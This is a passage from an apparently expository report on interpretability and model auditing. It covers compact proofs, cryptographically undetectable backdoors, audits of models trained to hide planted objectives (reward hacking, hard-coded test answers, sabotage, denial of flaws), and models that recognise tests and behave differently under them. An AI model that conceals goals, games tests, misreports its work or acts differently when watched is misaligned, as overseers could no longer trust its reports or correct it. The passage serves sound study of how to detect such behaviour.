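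Sometimes the second route becomes active only when the first one fails. GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, a few of which, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers disabled the name movers, the model's preference for the right name dropped by only about 5%, because other heads that had been doing little took over. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in 2023 after removing attention layers from a larger model, and named it the Hydra effect. Their model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the redundancy.

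Backups greatly increase the number of experiments a thorough search needs. A model with 1,024 attention heads needs 1,024 experiments per prompt to test each head alone, about 524,000 to test every pair, and about 178 million to test every group of three. Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter standard of completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after any set of heads is removed from both. They could not check every possible set, so they looked for the sets most likely to make the two behave differently, and some of those did.

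Barez and colleagues list feature absorption among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. A "weapons" feature might activate for guns and bombs but not for grenades, which have their own feature. Someone who used it as an alarm would miss grenades and would have no reason to expect this from the feature's name. The same survey lists instability. An autoencoder retrained from a different random start can learn different features, so the list of features is partly a product of the tool.

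Many impressive-looking results had also never been compared with results from an untrained network. When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, the usual summary scores, including how well a written label predicts when a feature is active, were often similar to those for trained models. One possible reason is that text already has plenty of structure, and a random network largely preserves it. Some features of trained models clearly do come from learned computation, but a good average score doesn't show which ones. If an open model's architecture is public, running the same analysis on an untrained copy takes little extra work and provides a baseline for the score.

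### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived guarantees from explanations on a task small enough to check. Their networks read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and have to name the largest, which gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starts, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

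The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. For the input 9, 10, 11, 12, the head therefore gives about 71% of its attention to 12 and 21% to 11, and the model outputs 12. Other parts of the network contribute very little. When the researchers zeroed the part that makes attention depend on a number's position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

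Most interpretability papers would stop there, but a proof must also account for the small unexplained parts on every input. The researchers therefore assumed that these parts took their worst possible values, then counted the inputs on which the network was still guaranteed to be right. This is a much stricter test than ordinary ablation, which replaces the unexplained parts with zeros or averages.

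Running all 16.8 million inputs also counts as a proof and requires no understanding of the network, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. The network's structure allows a shortcut. An attention head outputs a weighted average of what each number contributes, so mixing several wrong candidates can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. For example, the input 5, 12, 9, 3 has 12 as its largest number and 3 as its last. If the network is right on every arrangement that combines 12 and a final 3 with only 5s or only 9s, it must also be right on the mixture. It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. This proof takes about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than running every input, and still guarantees an average accuracy of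 95.31%.

To bring the computation below cubic scaling, the researchers had to use the rest of the explanation, including the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number being attended to, and the guarantees became much weaker.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
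| Use the full mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify a minor component, bounding its error carefully | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same, bounding its error crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

All these figures are averages over the 151 networks, whose true accuracy is the same in every row. In the last row, the proof is valid but certifies only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, too few to be useful.

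The fall from 70.2% to 34.9% comes from taking the worst case of each component separately. Suppose one component contributes 5 when some number y is 1 and 0 when y is 2, and a second contributes about 0 in the first case and about 5 in the second, give or take 0.1. Their total never drops below 4.9. Taking the two worst cases separately gives −0.1, because it lets y be 2 for the first component and 1 for the second. If we know that the second component depends mainly on y, we can add its average for each value of y to the first component before looking for the worst case, which recovers 4.9. Using this knowledge takes almost no extra work and doubles the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

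Nobody has a method of this kind for errors without a known pattern. Suppose 100 components each have an unexplained part that shifts the output up or down by 0.1. If the signs are random, the shifts mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 1. In the worst case they add up to 10. A network that scores the right answer 5 above the alternatives would nearly always be right in practice, but a proof that has to allow for a shift of 10 can't show this. When Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices behind the attention pattern one at a time and assumed that the errors combined as badly as possible, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why small errors don't build up, which would make this a permanent obstacle for proofs of the kind they attempted. One alternative they suggest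 is to argue about typical errors, which would establish something weaker than a proof.

The method can also be used to grade explanations. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks in which the simplified attention pattern was closer to the real one, so a tighter bound can indicate a better explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using bounds this way, whatever method produced the explanation. The mathematical argument also holds for any weights of the same architecture, and only the calculation has to be repeated for each model, so anyone with a downloaded copy could run it on that copy's exact weights.

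The obstacles are severe for language models, which are much larger than these networks and contain MLPs and rescaling steps that these networks lacked. More fundamentally, a proof needs a standard that a computer can check, such as "name the largest of four numbers", and "do not help anybody make a weapon" does not meet that requirement. A researcher could instead prove something about the output of a particular harm classifier, but the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the classifier.

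### Three explanations of the same networks

Later work has extended compact proofs to networks with an MLP, and has shown that an explanation can look complete when it isn't. The task comes from group theory. The network reads two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and has to name the single rearrangement that gives the same result as doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that such networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Later that year Stander and colleagues studied similar networks and described the mechanism in terms of cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. Both teams supported their accounts with causal experiments. In 2024 Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed, then tried to turn the explanations into proofs. Their own explanation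 let them guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained, in about a third of the time it takes to check every input. The earlier explanations alone gave them no useful guarantee.

The newer explanation builds on both earlier ones, so they weren't simply wrong. But experts needed three attempts to explain this kind of network well enough to support a bound, even though its 14,400 inputs can all be listed and mathematicians completely understand its task. More than half of the networks still fell short of 95%. Nobody could be confident that an explanation of a refusal circuit in a model with billions of parameters would need no further revision.

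### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

The unexplained parts discussed so far are accidents of training, but a developer could also hide something on purpose. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that there are backdoors that no practical inspection can detect.

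One of the paper's two main results concerns people who can only query a model. A malicious developer can backdoor any model so that nobody without the secret key can efficiently find an input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. This result assumes the security of digital signatures, which computers use to verify who issued a piece of software.

The other result bears more directly on open weights, because the inspector gets the architecture, the weights and the training data, yet still can't efficiently tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The developer only has to tamper with the random numbers that the training algorithm draws, and can leave the data and the algorithm itself unchanged. This result is stronger but covers a narrower class of models, those that pass the input through fixed random features and learn only what to do with the output. Language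 models adjust all their layers during training, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve, as most of modern cryptography does.

The second result limits what any future interpretability method can guarantee. A fast procedure for certifying from a model's weights that it has no hidden trigger would be sound if it never certified a backdoored model, and useful if it certified a good share of clean ones. A procedure that was both would distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. The theorem rules this out for the models it covers, unless its cryptographic assumptions are false.

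A backdoor's trigger may affect only a minute share of inputs, so guarantees about average behaviour remain possible but offer little protection against it. The 95.31% bound for the largest-number task leaves up to 787,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong, and one such input is enough for a backdoor. The theorem is not evidence that any released model contains a backdoor, and a less carefully built backdoor may be perfectly detectable. But when someone downloads a model from a developer she does not trust, an inspection that finds no backdoor can't fully replace knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

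### How much of a model can anyone understand?

Researchers draw different conclusions from these difficulties. Barez and colleagues distinguish an ambitious orientation, which aims for a complete account of a network, from a pragmatic one, which seeks methods that help with particular safety tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from the first towards the second in 2025. Its researchers now try to start from a concrete problem, choose a measurable stand-in for it, and keep a technique only if it beats simpler ones. Their disappointing results with sparse autoencoders were a major reason for the change. Classifiers built on autoencoder features were worse than ordinary probes on the raw activations at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training.

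Neel Nanda, who leads the team, argued for modest expectations in a May 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argues that current tools miss part of what a model computes and can't measure how much they miss, so a search that finds no deception is weak evidence that there is none. He accepts that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could fake its outputs, which is the case for relying on its internals instead. He recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence alongside behavioural tests and monitoring, though he thinks none of these layers is likely to be highly reliable.

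In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued the opposite in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition, the packing of unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He had helped produce some of that evidence. The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape. It also responds to the corners of pool tables and the noses of bullet trains, and round shapes inhibit it, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

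Cammarata attributes most of the apparent muddle to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then comes to detect related ones. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. These seemed unrelated until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them too. If he is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons without first training a second network to untangle them.

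Cammarata's headline figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, as "poles". In passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he also examined a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. A 2023 OpenAI effort that he took part in had managed 1.7% for the same model.

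With a random sample of 500, the margin of error on the 70% figure is about four percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the rise, but a change in tools and in the standard for success might. Mowshowitz points out that nobody has measured a like-for-like rise from 1.7% to 90%, since those two numbers come from different models. The 1.7% and 70% figures do come from the same model, but a person looking for a unifying idea with an AI system's help will sometimes find one that isn't there. A fair test would hide the neuron's responses to new text, ask for predictions of them from the label alone, and repeat the exercise on a network with random weights.

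*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for working with neurons directly. It found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with MLP neurons as with an autoencoder's features, and it introduced a method for tracing circuits through those neurons. The finding is about how many neurons an explanation needs, and it doesn't establish that each neuron has a single meaning.

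The reception was mixed, and some of the warmest praise came from people at OpenAI. OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee, called the essay potentially historic, but he wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that Cammarata might be wrong, or right about neurons and wrong about what follows. Nanda thought the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his objection that the essay's idea of a single meaning is too loose. Chris Potts of Stanford University regarded the work as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best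 models' internals, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis, with a technical paper to follow.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A label describes when a neuron is active, but not what thousands of active neurons do together or how attention moves their results around. Cammarata seems to agree that labels are only a start. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he compares neurons to control flow, the part of a program that determines which steps run next, and suggests asking what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out.

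Nanda's main objection concerns these combinations. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be harmless alone but part of a dangerous plan when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, too many to inspect by hand. Cammarata answers that each explained neuron constrains the explanations of its neighbours, as in a crossword, so a complete map may be easier to make than a map of only the parts that matter for safety. He expects AI agents to do most of the mapping. This is possible, though the essay labels the strongest version of this argument "highly speculative".

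For a guarantee, the 2–4% that nobody has explained matters most. Yu and colleagues produced refusals with circuits that took up less than 1% of a model, so the unexplained part is large enough to contain a whole behaviour. It may not be random either, since neurons involved in something rare would be among the hardest to label from ordinary text. Gross and colleagues studied networks that were far better understood than any language model. In the matrix that governs attention, the part they could explain was about 600 times larger than the next largest component, yet careless treatment of the small parts could still make a guarantee worthless.

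## Searching a released model for hidden behaviour

A researcher studying refusal knows which behaviour she wants to explain, but someone who downloads a model from a stranger may not know what kind of flaw to look for, or whether there is one. The model might favour one country in policy discussions, or cheat on programming problems it can't solve. If the behaviour appears only in certain contexts, ordinary tests can miss it, and asking the model about it may produce a false denial.

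Researchers test auditing methods on models whose flaws they already know. They usually plant the flaws by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A model with planted flaws is called a model organism. Most of the evidence on how often audits succeed comes from these models, so its value depends on how closely planted flaws resemble the ones that arise by accident.

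### The steps of an audit

Suppose a model is unusually hostile to AI regulation and the auditor does not know this. She starts by talking to it about many subjects and noting anything odd. She can also prompt it in ways its training may not have covered, such as writing the first words of its answer (prefilling), having it write the user's next message instead of its own reply (user sampling), or dropping the chat format and letting it continue raw text. A model that has learned to hide a behaviour when responding as an assistant may reveal it in these other formats.

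Next, the auditor runs a set of ordinary prompts and lists the sparse-autoencoder features that are most active. She might also use an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. Both methods produce many false leads. If she reads the labels of 50,000 features, and one harmless feature in a thousand has an alarming label, she will have about 50 false leads from the labels alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can sometimes reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and base its answer on that text. The auditor then learns nothing she couldn't have learned by reading the text herself.

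If a feature for criticism of AI regulation stands out, she weakens it. This should reduce the hostility without changing the model's views on other subjects. Doing the same to random directions, the usual control, should not have this effect.

Finally, she returns to the unmodified model with new pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a proposed law concerns AI or some other industry, and counts how often the model objects in each case. This step is necessary because an intervention can create the behaviour it appears to reveal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have.

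AI agents now do much of this work. In the published examples, when they find a suspicious feature, they tend to ask more questions without intervening on the feature.

### A blind audit and its automated replay

The best-known test of human auditors is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. They gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the scores are supposed to measure. They did this by training it on documents that described the behaviour, and then trained it to conceal the objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the objective.

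That result is encouraging, but it comes from four attempts to find one flaw. People can't repeat the game once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce, so in 2025 Anthropic had AI agents play it, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes. A single agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents often got stuck on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Because Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, these figures may overstate the agents' ability.

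Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. An outside auditor of an open-weight model can reproduce the interpretability analysis but can't reproduce the search without the training data.

### Internal tools against good questions

AuditBench uses 56 flawed models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, among them flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations and on documents that describe the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The simpler method only showed the models good answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, while the tougher one, KTO, also penalised confessions.

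An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, with one additional tool at a time, and finished with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with an auxiliary model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
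| Chat and user sampling, with an auxiliary model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with an auxiliary model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best questioning methods outperformed every tool that examined the model's internals. Without the auxiliary model, these methods did no better than ordinary chat, so the way they sampled does not explain their success by itself. The agent seldom used them well on its own. In two thirds of the runs where it could call text completion, it never did.

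The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the simpler training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same training against confession, and they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points on models given KTO training. An auditor with a downloaded model wouldn't know which group it belonged to.

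The example of hostility to AI regulation comes from this benchmark. In one version of that model, an agent using ordinary chat exposed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoders, the agent found features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14. The internal evidence was clearly useful, but prefilling with prompts from the auxiliary model led to success in 15 runs. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No internal tool helped expose this behaviour. User sampling exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version, because the model generated messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

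Some failures came from the agent rather than the tool. One model hard-coded the expected test answers into its programs instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic puzzle questions. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Their results show what Haiku 4.5 could do with these tools in late 2025 or early 2026, and a more capable agent might get more from them.

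Questioning the model also does well on other benchmarks, with exceptions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Pando* that a tool for examining a model's internals can look useful merely because nobody tried asking the model properly. They trained 720 models to make decisions by a hidden rule, and varied whether each model explained its decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, questioning matched or beat every internal method. When they were false or missing, the situation that worries safety researchers most, some internal methods helped. Methods that use gradients to estimate which inputs mattered improved predictions by only 3 to 5 percentage points, and a related method called relevance patching did best. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

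*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) addressed a narrower problem, finding which of 141 tasks an attacker had corrupted in each of 108 fine-tuned models. Comparing the next-word probabilities of the fine-tuned and original models identified the corrupted task more often than did two comparisons of their internal states. Internal signals ranked every corrupted task in the top three only when the auditor also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison, which auditors usually don't have.

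Another approach is to train models to report their own hidden behaviour. In November 2026 *WaXup* tested this on smaller, 14-billion-parameter AuditBench models and reported an average gain of 4.7 percentage points over its baseline, a 31% relative improvement. These figures imply that the models still disclosed the behaviour only about a fifth of the time.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Even these modest results may overstate how well tools that examine a model's internals work. A flaw is usually planted by training the model on thousands of examples about one subject, and this training leaves traces in the model that are largely unrelated to the flaw itself.

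Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how easy the mark is to read. They ran a model and its fine-tuned copy on 10,000 passages of random web text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens they computed

δ = average over passages of (h_fine-tuned − h_original),

where h is the residual stream in the middle layer. They then converted δ into words, and separately added it to the model's activations while it wrote. A model that had learned false facts about baking cakes produced words such as "culinary". When they asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a physicist and added δ, it started writing about cake.

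The study covered 33 model organisms built on seven models. A GPT-5 agent that saw these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms when it could send five prompts, and for 82% when it could send none. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training example concerns cake, the model can lower its training error by favouring cake slightly on every input. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along δ with its value from the original model. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text. Both changes fit overfitting. In the third model, replacing other directions also did damage, so the result on ordinary text was unclear.

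Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace, which is the main objection to using planted flaws as evidence. A developer who accidentally teaches a model to flatter people does so through a huge and varied set of examples. An auditing tool that detects a single out-of-place subject may find nothing in that model.

Other shortcuts have similar causes. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs often exposed facts that researchers had planted, because the training documents had described those facts as surprising. The main demonstration in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that plays a guessing game and must not say its secret word, "tree". The activation oracle reveals the word, but a word that is active inside the model and absent from the conversation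 stands out, and an accidental flaw may not involve one.

AuditBench fits this pattern, since its internal tools helped only on models trained on documents about a single behaviour. The other models were trained on equal numbers of ordinary and flawed conversations. But the benchmark wasn't designed to separate this explanation from others, and the two groups differ in more than the variety of their training data.

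One reply to the objection is that some real threats involve narrow fine-tuning. Anyone can take a popular open model, train it on a few thousand examples to promote a product or insert insecure code, and upload the copy. An auditor can compare that copy with the original, and Minder and colleagues found that the comparison still worked when they replaced the original with a version from before its chat training. But a careful attacker could hide the trace by mixing unrelated text into the training data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average score no longer passed the mark for identifying the general subject, although some models also learned the planted facts less well.

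The other reply is that researchers can build better model organisms. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) disagree in *How to train your model organism*, because mixing in chat data made a model's written reasoning less like the original's in all six of their comparisons. They prefer to train on pairs of better and worse answers, then average the resulting weights with those of the original model. In one example, a mix of 80% newly trained model and 20% original kept the bias about as strong, while medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning moved back towards the original.

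### Tests on more natural flaws

Wang and colleagues used these methods to plant three biases in Llama 3.1 8B. On medical questions, the models leaned towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, treating young patients aggressively, or giving Asian patients low doses. A medical model could plausibly pick up any of these biases from its training data. The kind of readable trace that Minder and colleagues found was almost absent. Every model trained without added chat data scored at least 0.989 on a scale where 1 means no such trace.

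An agent then audited 163 of these models. It found the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. All three internal tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made it worse at finding the age bias. Questioning worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). This suggests that internal tools can help even without the giveaway trace, though not consistently. The agent also started with ten answers in which the bias was present, which a real auditor would not have.

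A poorly made model organism can also make a tool look worse than it is. Some of the Pando models had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no" and gave no reasons when asked. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models using a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into likely next words, tended to improve most on the models whose abilities improved most. It also worked better on the less damaged models among 19 from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which had found that interpretability results depend strongly on how researchers train the organism. These are correlations, and in the medical models the pattern reversed for the gender bias. Still, they mean that planted flaws aren't always easier to find than natural ones. A benchmark score depends partly on the training method, which can make a tool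 look better or worse than it is.

The most direct evidence on natural behaviour comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which studied models without planting any behaviour in them. The researchers ran models on real user conversations, had an AI agent pick out unexpected behaviour, and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function called randomNum(max, min), claiming in 26 of 30 answers that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the range is 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 answers, because it had been relying on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

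The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into a test. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit, then predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. It worked either from the text alone or with one of three tools for reading the model's internals: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in prose. None of the tools improved its predictions on either of the two models studied. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after an overnight attempt to optimise how the predictor used each tool.

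The tools influenced the predictor, but they misled it about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but almost never connected the two. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The words "max" and "min" do not stand out in a program that contains them the way "tree" does in a conversation that never mentions trees.

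This is strong evidence that success on planted secrets doesn't carry over to every natural behaviour. But explaining a known behaviour is a different task from finding one that nobody has noticed. The study also tested only methods that read activations. It excluded the causal methods, steering and activation patching, because using them would have come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to guess. Karvonen and colleagues add that anyone able to edit the prompt could get the answer directly. They see the result mainly as a warning about harder questions, where no such check exists.

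Defenders of these tools often say they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which people then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which natural-language autoencoders had suggested hypotheses. In each, Claude Opus could guess the same cause from a description of the behaviour. Four cases are few, and a plausible guess is easier to recognise once the answer is known, but a tool that examines a model's internals should at least have to do better than guessing from a description.

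### What a clean audit means

An audit that finds nothing should make a hidden flaw seem less likely. How much less depends on how often the method finds flaws that exist and how often it clears models that have none.

Consider an illustrative group of 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden flaw. The audit detects 60% of flaws and clears 95% of sound models. It therefore misses 40 flawed models and clears 855 sound ones. Of the 895 models with a clean result, 40 are flawed, or about 4.5%. In general,

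P(flaw | clean result) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c],

where p is the chance of a flaw before the audit, d is the detection rate and c is the share of sound models that the audit clears.

Now suppose that the 60% detection rate was measured on planted flaws, and that the method detects only 20% of natural ones. It misses 80 flawed models instead of 40, so 80 of the 935 models with a clean result are flawed. That is about 8.6%, only slightly below the original 10%. An alarm is also weaker evidence of a flaw, because there are fewer true alarms and just as many false ones.

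| Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean result | Chance of a flaw after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the method flags flawed and sound models at the same rate, so its result gives no information about whether a model is flawed. An audit could do no better against an undetectable backdoor.

Repeating an audit helps only if the second attempt can catch what the first one missed. If two methods with unrelated errors each detect 60% of flaws, two clean results would bring the chance of a flaw down to about 1.9%. If both methods rely on the same trace of narrow fine-tuning, they will miss the same flaws, and the second clean result adds almost no evidence. This is a reason to combine internal tools with questioning, even where questioning does better on average, provided that the two catch different flaws.

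Nobody has measured well how often audits find natural flaws, or how often they report flaws in sound models. AuditBench can't measure the second rate because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour, the agent knows there is one to find, and it always makes ten guesses. An auditor of an ordinary release must be able to conclude that nothing is wrong.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include sound models. They fine-tuned five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model, training three to sabotage Anthropic's work and using two as harmless controls. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and a human researcher, given two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, classified all five correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because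 clear evidence against the other two was lost among thousands of conversations. The harmless models also misbehaved at times, and one filed a false report while acting as a monitor, so a real audit would have had to follow up on them too.

This audit examined behaviour, and the models made no attempt to hide, so it provides little evidence about a model that conceals its aims or recognises an audit. It also covered only three saboteurs and two sound models. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time, and one that clears only 22% of sound models would clear both about as often. To support the 60% and 95% in the illustration, researchers would need dozens of flawed and sound models, with flaws that arose during ordinary training.

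## Checking whether a model behaves in use as it does under test

The saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues audited did not try to hide. A model that recognises a test could behave well until the test ends, and its results would then be poor evidence of how it treats real users. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It need not involve an intention to deceive, since a model may simply have learned that exam-like questions call for careful answers.

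Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and they sometimes remark there that a request looks like a test. Developers count these remarks, but the count can fall while recognition rises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Asking afterwards is also unreliable, because the question may give the model an idea it did not have while it was working. With open weights, a researcher can look for recognition in the activations during the test and change it there, even if the model never mentions it.

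### Finding a direction for recognition

The method starts with pairs of prompts that share a task and differ in whether they suggest a test or ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 such pairs, with openings such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". In each layer they computed

v = average over pairs of (h_real user − h_evaluator),

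where h is the activation at the prompt's last token, and then scaled v to length 1. To suppress recognition, a researcher steers the model along this direction during the test, at a strength set relative to the typical length of an activation in that layer. She then runs the safety tests again and compares the results.

First, she has to check that the direction tracks recognition. In six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, Heidari and colleagues found a layer where the direction separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. (AUROC is the probability that a random example of one kind scores higher than a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) But benchmark questions also look different from conversations, so the direction may track that difference instead of recognition.

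Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested how much this difference in appearance matters in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on benchmark questions and user chats classified 94.5% of ordinary user requests as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark format, and none of the conversational test prompts. A second probe, trained on both kinds of prompt in both formats, misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten user requests and correctly classified every conversational test prompt. However, the test and user prompts still came from different collections, so the second probe may partly have learned to tell the collections apart.

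Another difficulty is that nobody knows which prompts a model truly recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create such a record by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then applied linear probes, the Jacobian Lens and activation oracles to activations from before the sign appeared. None of these methods reliably predicted the sign. A trained sign may not match natural recognition, but the result means that a method that scores well on obvious contrasts may still misjudge individual prompts.

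A direction can also influence what a model writes about tests without predicting when the model will mention them. Heidari and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards the evaluator side and raised its score for stated awareness by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Without steering, the direction's reading of a prompt had a correlation below 0.19 with stated awareness in all six models. The correlations were low partly because the models rarely mentioned tests, with at least 93.9% of each model's answers scoring zero.

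### Ruling out side effects

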